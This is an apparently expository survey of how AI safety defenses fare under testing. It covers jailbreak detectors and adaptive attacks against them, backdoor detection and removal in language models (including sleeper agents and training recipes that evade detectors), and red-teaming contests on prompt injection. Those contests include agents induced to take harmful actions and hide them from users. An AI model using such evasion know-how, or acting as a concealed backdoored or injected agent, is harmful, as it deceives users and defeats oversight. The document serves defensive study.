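where μ is the average for a group of known prompts and Σ records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more if that measurement is normally stable. RTV computes one distance to harmless prompts and one to plain harmful requests, and flags the new prompt if even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. It leaves plain harmful requests to the model's own refusals. Its designers need no example jailbreaks to set it up, which avoids JBShield's dependence on known families.

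All the tests of RTV described so far come from Derya and Sunar and used Llama 3 8B. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts they had optimized against JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133, or 81%. The harmless test prompts were tidy instructions from Alpaca, which also supplied harmless prompts for calibration. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on such prompts gave several times as many false alarms among real users, so RTV's false-positive rate in a working chatbot could be much higher than 5%.

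Attacks aimed at the old defense are easier to catch, so Derya and Sunar also designed two attacks against RTV itself, again with full knowledge. Many developers don't test their defenses this thoroughly. The better attack succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. It got the model to stop refusing on about 95% of prompts, so it wasn't simply broken, but it usually couldn't evade the detector at the same time.

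There are still reasons to expect a better attack. Derya and Sunar stopped each search at 600 steps, and the average search used 515, so most were probably cut off at the limit. They also tried only to make their attack prompts resemble harmless ones, although RTV also passes anything that resembles a plain harmful request.

The paper's explanation for the result is also uncertain. It argues that weakening refusal and resembling a harmless prompt pull the activations in opposite directions. But it reports that harmless prompts have positive cosines with the refusal direction, and the first part of its attack's printed formula also rewards positive cosines. Unless the printed sign is a mistake, both aims push the activations in the same direction at that layer, and the search must have failed for some other reason. The paper cites earlier attacks that defeated similar distance-based detectors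 by manipulating embeddings directly, and leaves open whether they would defeat RTV.

RTV also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without adapting their attacks to the defense. It caught only 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%. PAIR's prompts are in fluent, ordinary language, and their activations are close to those of harmless prompts. The repair removed the weakness that Derya and Sunar had found, but it protects less well than JBShield against these two attacks, which were already public.

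### Known attacks that stayed blocked

The later studies mostly confirmed the original results when they used the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues used a different judge from Zou and colleagues, but their automated attacks had similarly low success rates against circuit breakers. GCG succeeded on 2.9% of requests, compared with 2.5% in the original test, and PAIR on 5.4%, compared with 7.5%. The other four automated attacks each succeeded on 1.7% or less.

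For StruQ and SecAlign, the comparable test is the Combined Attack, which joins several well-known tricks without optimization. On OpenPromptInjection, it scored 0.52 against undefended Llama 3, 0.03 against StruQ and 0.06 against SecAlign. On MMLU-PI, the scores were 0.46 without a defense, 0.10 with StruQ and 0.14 with SecAlign.

Jia and colleagues cite these remaining scores as evidence that even existing attacks have some effect. But chance could account for all of SecAlign's score of 0.14 on MMLU-PI. SecAlign's model gives a wrong answer to 66% of ordinary exam questions. If it ignored the injection and its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would still give the attacker's answer 22% of the time. Adapting the Combined Attack to the defenses made it slightly more effective against StruQ and slightly less effective against SecAlign.

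JBShield performed similarly on public attacks. In Derya and Sunar's comparison, it correctly classified 77% to 100% of prompts for each of nine known attacks, with a mean of 95%. However, JBShield as its developers designed it requires examples of each attack family in advance.

Known attacks were sometimes enough. One defeated GPT-4o mini in Jia and colleagues' set-up, and six automated attacks together broke DERTA on 68.3% of requests. Defenses that did stop known attacks protected operators against people who copy old prompts, but a determined attacker could soon find a new one that worked. Li and colleagues' red teamers averaged 13.9 minutes per successful attack on circuit breakers. Chen and colleagues put the computation time for a GCG attack at a little over 30 minutes per injection.

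## Tests of backdoor detection and removal

With backdoors, the attacker acts before the defender, whereas jailbreak attackers respond to a defense that has already been built. Suppose the cinema's developers download a free model that its publisher has trained to give away discount codes whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The developers don't know the phrase, or even whether one exists, and have only the finished model and some harmless messages to try on it.

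A backdoor can also be "unseen" in several ways. It may have a new trigger, such as a style of sentence instead of a rare word, or a new planted behavior, such as writing insecure code instead of giving one fixed reply. It may be in a different model. The attacker may also have used a different training recipe (how fast and how long the model learns from the planted examples) or a different poisoning rate (the share of training examples that carry the trigger). A detector that handles new triggers may still fail when the recipe changes.

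Backdoor defenses also have different goals, and success at one is little evidence of success at another.

| Goal | What the defender examines | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Find a backdoored model | A whole model, before anyone uses it | The detector flags it and passes clean models |
| Find a triggered input | Each message, while the model is in use | The detector flags messages with the trigger and passes the rest |
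| Remove a backdoor | A model that may have one | The trigger stops working and the model stays useful |

Thousands of triggered inputs from one backdoored model are all examples of one backdoor, much as rewordings of an attack all belong to one attack family. Testing whether a method can detect backdoored models therefore requires many separately trained models, which is expensive when the models are large.

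### Finding a backdoored model

Most detectors of backdoored models use one of two approaches. In trigger inversion, the defender tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a model that sorts texts into categories, the defender picks a label y* that an attacker might want and searches for a text t that minimizes the average of

−log p(y* | x + t)

over ordinary inputs x that belong in another category. If some short text pushes almost every input to the same wrong label, the model probably has a backdoor. In weight analysis, the defender needs no inputs. One version trains many clean and backdoored models, then fits a "meta classifier" to statistics of their weights, such as the average and maximum in each layer.

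In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), Yan, Mo and colleagues tested two trigger inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta classifier that had won a detection competition. They began with a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
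| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using three training recipes. The moderate recipe followed common practice. The aggressive one used a higher learning rate and continued training long after the backdoor worked. The conservative one used fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough.

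The tests covered two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, for 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. In one case, the meta classifier's detection rate on models trained to recognize hate speech fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the meta classifier, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. On one dataset, PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoored models even with moderate training, so its detection rate could not fall much further.

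Yan and colleagues looked for the causes of the failures in one of these settings. After moderate training, the loss that trigger inversion minimizes was about 0.6 at the true trigger. After conservative training it was about 5.0, so trigger inversion would probably have rejected the true trigger even if the search had found it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and nearby texts didn't help guide the search toward it. The meta classifier failed because aggressive training had moved the weights far outside the range of the models it was trained on.

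An attacker loses little by using these recipes. The conservative backdoors still worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs, and the aggressive ones on 100% in five of six cases. The models' accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The study covers only one small model and two classification tasks. It also used the trigger inversion detectors as released, so new thresholds might let them catch some of the backdoors they missed.

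### What the TrojAI program found

The largest test of such detectors comes from TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the program's final results ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). A test team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained 19,264 models over successive rounds, about half with backdoors. Other teams submitted detectors as sealed programs, which NIST ran on hidden models. Different people therefore planted the backdoors and built the detectors, which is unusual in this field.

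The table gives the best AUROC for trigger inversion in some rounds. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

| Round | Models in the hidden test | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic analysis, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
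| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores are high, but the teams adjusted their detectors for each round. When the test team ran detectors from one image round on models from two others, some did badly. One team's detectors worked well in their own round but poorly in the rounds before and after it. Another team's later detectors also worked on some earlier rounds, so experience with more kinds of backdoor helped. Moving a detector from images to language took substantial new work.

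Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors were robust to changes in a model's architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of training passes and the trigger's characteristics. This agrees with what Yan and colleagues had found on a much smaller scale.

The perfect score for large language models comes from only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, random guessing would rank all 12 correctly about once in 924 tries, so the score is probably not luck. But detecting six out of six is still compatible with missing up to 39% of similar backdoored models.

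One of the detectors with a perfect score, BAIT, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has written the first token of its planted reply, it tends to continue with the rest, even after a harmless prompt. BAIT tries every possible first token and checks whether the model continues with unusually high confidence. It also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round without any adjustment. Across 125 models, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods, although its developers had made 113 of those models. BAIT relies on the planted reply being fixed, so it has much less to search for when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code that is worded differently each time.

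The official tests also left out weak backdoors. In the language-model round, NIST included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. A separate team later tried the four best detectors, each with an AUROC of 1.00, on 12 models whose backdoors had missed that threshold. Scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weak backdoors had made much less difference, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05. Weak backdoors matter because an attacker who can send the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

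Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues argue that in large language models, triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete.

### Finding a triggered input

Many detectors of triggered inputs compare a model's activations on each new input with its activations on ordinary ones. They rely on triggered and ordinary inputs producing separable patterns. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed this separation for a diverse set of published attacks. They then designed attacks that weakened the separation while keeping the backdoor effective, and the detectors that relied on it performed poorly.

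Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a detector that doesn't read activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given output. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. An answer that depends on a backdoor should follow a different pattern. For a new input x, the score is the average over a set of trusted examples z of

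corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where w stands for the changed weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the answer the original model gave to x. A low correlation is a sign of a backdoor.

Keenan and colleagues planted the language-model backdoors themselves, following earlier researchers' designs. In the simple backdoor, a fixed tag made the model reply with one hostile sentence. The contextual backdoor produced the same reply when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Training for the obscured backdoor also penalized differences between the model's activations on triggered and ordinary inputs. The table gives AUROCs at the end of training. The first four detectors all use activations as input.

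| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obscured | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The result on the contextual backdoor is the most impressive, because the trigger has no fixed wording and the other detectors, except TED, did little better than chance. Three of the four detected it even less reliably than the backdoor built to evade them.

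The obscured backdoor is a weaker test of functional attribution than it appears, because its training hid differences in activations, which this detector doesn't use. An adaptive test would need a backdoor trained so that its loss rises and falls with the loss on ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues don't report such a test.

Another difficulty is that every successful trigger produced the same hostile sentence, which ordinary inputs did not. The score depends partly on the model's answer, so the detector may have responded to an unusual reply as well as to an unusual process. A filter that searched for the sentence would have caught these cases too. Keenan and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because in models that follow different rules for different personas, their method separated answers by the rule as well as by the wording. A more direct check would include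 harmless requests that call for the hostile sentence, such as a request to translate it.

For images, they used backdoored models from BackdoorBench, a public collection, and measured

DER = (fall in attack success rate − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2,

where either fall counts as zero if the rate went up. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version of the detector that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best older defense. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above doing nothing. Part of that decline may be because backdoors planted with so few examples work less often, which leaves less for any defense to prevent. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest DER for each test. An operator who doesn't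 know which inputs carry a trigger can't do that.

### Probes on sleeper agents

The simple backdoor copies one from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors that survived standard safety training. A "sleeper agent" is a model that behaves well until its input contains a sign that it is in real use. Later that year, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the same company reported that linear probes could predict when these models were about to misbehave, with AUROCs above 0.99. They trained the probes on the model's activations for a few generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous, without any examples of the trigger.

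The probes detect a backdoor only while it is active, so they don't show whether a model that is behaving normally has one. An operator could use them to monitor a deployed model, but they would miss the backdoor in an inspection before release unless the inspector happened to use the trigger.

TrojAI's researchers also found that linear probes could detect backdoor behavior in language models, often best in the early to middle layers, but the probes' performance depended considerably on how the testers had trained the behavior into the model. A probe that works on sleeper agents trained one way may therefore do worse on those trained another way. Probes also depend on activations, so they face the same threat as the detectors that Qi and colleagues defeated. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal they found may be a product of how researchers trained the sleeper agents, and may be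 absent from a model that became deceptive on its own.

### Removing a backdoor

A removal method has to stop the trigger from working without ruining the model. TrojAI combined the two aims in one measure,

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept).

If removal cuts the ASR from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, fidelity is 0.9 (the proportional drop in ASR) × 0.9 (the share of accuracy kept), or 0.81. A method that destroys the model's accuracy scores close to zero even if it disables the backdoor.

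Most published tests of backdoor defenses are easy. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defenses and found that over 73% had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of realistic photographs. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defenses themselves, including methods that clean the training data or change the training. Several did well on simple images. On ImageNet-1K, the hardest dataset, only Metasift brought the ASR to about 1% or less while keeping accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others either left the backdoor working or badly damaged the model. But Metasift failed on the easier CIFAR-100 images against a subtle attack that leaves the training labels correct, reducing accuracy to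 single digits.

### How quickly cleaned models relearn

A backdoor may also be only dormant when the ASR is low after removal. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They cleaned backdoored models with five leading methods, all of which made the ASR very low. They then trained each cleaned model for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger.

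The backdoor came back in all the cleaned models. The attack success rate recovered by an average of about 82 points after ANP and about 85 points after FST, two of the best methods. Models that had never had a backdoor didn't learn one from the same training, so the cleaned models must have kept some trace of theirs.

For comparison, the researchers cleaned models using the real trigger with correct labels, which a defender normally can't do. On CIFAR-10 with one common classifier, this reduced the average ASR from 99.1% to 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%. Lasting removal is therefore possible, at least for someone who knows the trigger.

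To find out why the other methods failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, w₀, with those of the cleaned model, w₁:

w(t) = (1 − t)·w₀ + t·w₁.

When removal used the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until w₀ made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the standard methods, the ASR usually rose above 20% soon after w₀ made up more than half. The standard methods had left the model so close to the backdoored one that a little training was enough to bring the backdoor back.

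Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), reconstructs an approximate trigger and computes each training update at a point part of the way back towards w₀. This pushes the cleaned model farther from the backdoored one. In the same CIFAR-10 test, PAM reduced the ASR to 2.2%, and retraining raised it to 4.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, retraining raised it from 1.6% to 7.5%, and to 14.3% for one type of backdoor. PAM is a large improvement, but the researchers used different step sizes for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. They report, however, that results varied little once the step was large enough.

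An attacker who can retrain a cleaned model could also plant a new backdoor in it, so retraining mainly measures what removal left behind. The danger is greater if the model's next owner trains it on data that contains a few more triggered examples. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor without altering the cleaned models, by adding small computed changes to triggered images. This raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 66 percentage points on average. When they computed the changes for one removal method and tried them on models cleaned by other methods, the ASR averaged 32%.

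### BackFlush and its cost in text quality

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) claims to remove backdoors from language models without any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. The defender trains a suspect model on extra harmless questions and answers, then makes it unlearn them. The original backdoor disappears along with the extra material. One version unlearns by gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on that material. The preferred version, RoPE, rotates the model's internal representations of the material to point in the opposite direction.

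The researchers planted all the backdoors themselves. The table compares the model before and after removal for each kind of trigger. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after RoPE | Perplexity before | Perplexity after RoPE | Perplexity after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 95.6% | 0.9% | 5.73 | 6.74 | 11.29 |
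| Repeated words | 95.0% | 0.4% | 5.67 | 6.89 | 11.27 |
| Phrases | 99.3% | 0.1% | 6.01 | 6.93 | 13.79 |
| Patterns | 96.5% | 0.5% | 5.67 | 7.02 | 10.39 |
| All four | 98.7% | 1.0% | 6.79 | 5.99 | 11.28 |

RoPE almost eliminated all four kinds of trigger. When each kind was tested alone, RoPE raised perplexity by 15% to 24%, a noticeable loss of quality, while gradient ascent roughly doubled perplexity. With all four together, perplexity fell after RoPE, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, so the figures are weak evidence about harder work such as programming.

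The result covers several triggers but only one way of planting them. The defender also had an advantage because BackFlush cleaned the model with TriviaQA, the same set of ordinary questions that the researchers had mixed with the poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data. The paper compares BackFlush with seven other defenses but not with plain further training on TriviaQA, so it doesn't show how much the unlearning step contributes. It also doesn't report whether the backdoors return after a little retraining, as they did in the image classifiers. The text names 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, but the main results table lists Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion, which makes the work hard to reproduce.

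BackFlush also includes a detector, which relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns another backdoor more easily than a clean one does. Rachapudi and colleagues criticize other defenses for needing a clean model for comparison, but this detector needs one too. They tested it by planting backdoors from one half of a set of artificial triggers and trying a new trigger from the other half, so the planted and test triggers were alike. The gap between the backdoored and clean models was clear even with a single planted backdoor, but Rachapudi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for models with harmless extra training.

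### Whether researchers' backdoors can stand in for an attacker's

Researchers plant their own backdoors because they can't measure how many a detector misses in downloaded models if nobody knows which models have one. Keenan and colleagues add that researchers can't readily obtain models that have become deceptive on their own, so planted backdoors serve as a repeatable substitute. They say they hope detectors will also work on models that became deceptive without a planted backdoor.

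The backdoors researchers build for tests differ from real attacks mainly in what their makers want. Researchers usually want a backdoor that works reliably and trains quickly. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker trains the model only once and may accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find. In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, most triggers were visible, most attacks relied on wrong labels, and the five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only 9 of the papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

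In other respects, a researcher's backdoor may be harder to find than a real one. Yan and colleagues controlled the whole training process, as someone who publishes a finished model does. An attacker who can only add documents to a public dataset can't choose the learning rate or when training stops.

A detector's failure on a researcher's backdoor is stronger evidence than its success. If researchers can evade it by changing the learning rate, so can an attacker with the same control over training. A detector that finds every planted backdoor may still miss kinds that the testers didn't think to plant. Testers can make success stronger evidence by giving one team the detector's code and asking it to plant backdoors that evade it, while another team runs the detector without knowing which models are clean. TrojAI had separate teams and hidden test models, but its test team designed the rounds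 to find out what makes detection hard in general, not to defeat a particular detector.

TrojAI's researchers found that ordinary training sometimes produces "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that act like triggers, so even the clean models in a detection test can contain them. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. If a detector flags such a model, the result counts as a false alarm, although an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

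## Red-teaming competitions, bug bounties and deployed systems

When researchers plant their own backdoors or run their own attacks, a defense has to withstand only what those researchers think of, so companies and government institutes also pay outsiders to attack AI systems. In a red-teaming competition, many people attack the same models for a share of a prize, while in a bug bounty, a company pays people who report a working attack. Both can attract hundreds of attackers, as the contest run by Nasr and colleagues did, and can test models that companies have already released.

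### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

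Each of the 41 tasks began with a recorded conversation in which an agent was working for a user. The participant wrote text for one place an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and the agent then took one turn. In most tasks, the attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the final answer.

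Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, but the organizers hid the models' names from them. The organizers also asked companies to turn off any separate filters, so the results apply to the models and not to complete products.

The message depends heavily on the denominator. The table leaves out four warm-up tasks.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
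| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Tasks broken at least once | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the share of attempts that succeeded, but less than three times as vulnerable by the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded. The share of attempts gives a rough idea of how much work an attack takes, while the share of tasks shows whether a persistent group can get through at all.

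Neither figure determines the other. Claude faced about 324 attempts per task on average. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success on every task, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 tasks, but they broke only 13. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, or attracted less effort. The 24 unbroken tasks were not necessarily safe, since zero successes in 324 independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.9%.

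Participants could try an attack freely, then choose whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

The ASR also depends on how success is defined. Here, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer met other criteria, chiefly concealment. But a user can still lose money from a payment that the agent discloses afterwards, so the rate of harmful actions matters too. Gemini carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its final answer met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second figure was only 24%. Dividing its ASR of 0.5% by 0.24 suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

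Meta SecAlign, the 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore injected instructions, faced only the 29 tasks without images. Participants broke it too, at a notably higher rate than they broke the Claude and GPT models. Successes against it began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. A test that stopped after 4,000 attempts would have made the model look stronger than it was.

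The paper describes all these rates as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. That claim is too strong because, although the extra knowledge does make attacks easier, an average over 464 people of mixed skill doesn't limit how often the best attacker could succeed with more time.

### Why it matters which model an attack came from

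After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and task. They reran these 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and on two others. (Models that can't process images got a slightly smaller set.)

| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more | 44% to 81% |
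| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks that broke the most robust model worked about half the time or more on every other model. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry. This is probably because simple tricks are enough to break a weak model, and developers of stronger models have already trained against those tricks.

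A test set built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look invulnerable. With only the Qwen attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score, although people who attacked it directly succeeded on 13 tasks. The full set has the same problem to a lesser degree. Claude failed on 2.5% of it, or about 67 attacks, and participants had developed at least a third of those on Claude itself. Without them, its failure rate would have been no more than about 1.7%.

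The problem also affects comparisons between old and new models. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but competitors had not spent three weeks looking for attacks on it, while the older model's score includes attacks found by testing that model.

To limit misuse, the organizers released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A researcher who used them to test a new defense for one of those closed models would find an attack success rate near zero with or without the defense.

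The transfer results come from only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, which makes attacks look more transferable than they would if people had developed them separately. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks covering 21 of the 41 tasks and nine models. A random split of the data would put near-copies like these in both the training and test sets.

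### Later rounds of the competition

The organizers planned to repeat the competition with new tasks and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its first open-weight model, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan opened a new version of the site with $300,000 in prizes for breaking AI agents, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

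Success rates from different contests are hard to compare because the tasks, models and rules change. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in an earlier contest, a rate of 3.4%. The rate in the later contest was almost the same, at 3.2%, but that contest also required concealment and used newer models, so the similar rates don't mean that models had stopped improving.

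Reflection reports several kinds of test on one model, Beam. In two simulated workplaces, one fixed injection succeeded 3.1% and 3.6% of the time. Adding a short instruction to ignore commands in retrieved data lowered these rates to 0.3% and 0%. Reflection cautions that these rates measure resistance to one attack that doesn't adapt.

It also commissioned Gray Swan's automated attacker, which makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario and has learned from attacks that people submitted to the competitions. Individual prompt injections rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. This attacker had trained against Claude models, so one trained against Beam might do better.

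### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic used a bug bounty to test one of its own defenses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then varied these examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques.

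One classifier checks the user's input. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and the answer has T tokens, training this second classifier minimizes

λ × (loss for predicting the next token) + Σ (loss for predicting y from the first t tokens),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T and λ sets the weight of the first part. The classifier thus learns to judge from each partial answer whether the whole will be harmful.

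Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks rather than trying to stop every jailbreak. They define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and obtains highly detailed and specific harmful information. They reason that someone without expertise would need help with many separate steps to make such a weapon and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of limited use.

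Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. From usage logs, they estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, and nobody got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

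An error in the software around the classifier caused one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed it, which is a good reason to attack whole systems.

The paper also reports that a different version of the classifiers, not the one tested in the bounty, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The bounty prototype refused far more often. The version with few extra refusals covered only chemical weapons, and its main test was automated. In that test, it refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

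### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers could get past the older design by making an answer look harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the answer together with the question. To save computation, a lightweight classifier can check every conversation and send only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. In the final system, the lightweight classifier is a probe on the model's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

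Paid red teamers tried to get four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. "Universal" in the table means that the attack gets answers to all eight at that level.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
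|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in computation are large and well supported, but the evidence on security is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four, but that ranking depends on a single high-risk attack. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one such attack about 48% of the time, and even at the older design's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The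 systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%, or 1 request in 2,000, but most people never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a working chemist could be refused much more often than average.

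### What a number of hours means

A claim such as "no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours" gives the attackers' effort in a unit most readers understand and implies a limit on how often they succeed. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate at 3/4,720, or about one per 1,570 hours. Using the low estimate of the attackers' time, 3,242 hours, the limit is about one per 1,080 hours.

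The total includes the time of everyone who failed, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need 1,000 hours. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the older design reported spending an average of 27 hours each. If the older design's testers worked as fast as those who attacked the final system, at about 114 attempts an hour, their 695,000 attempts took roughly 6,100 hours. The same defense could then be described as taking 1,500 hours of testing per universal jailbreak or 27 hours of a successful attacker's time.

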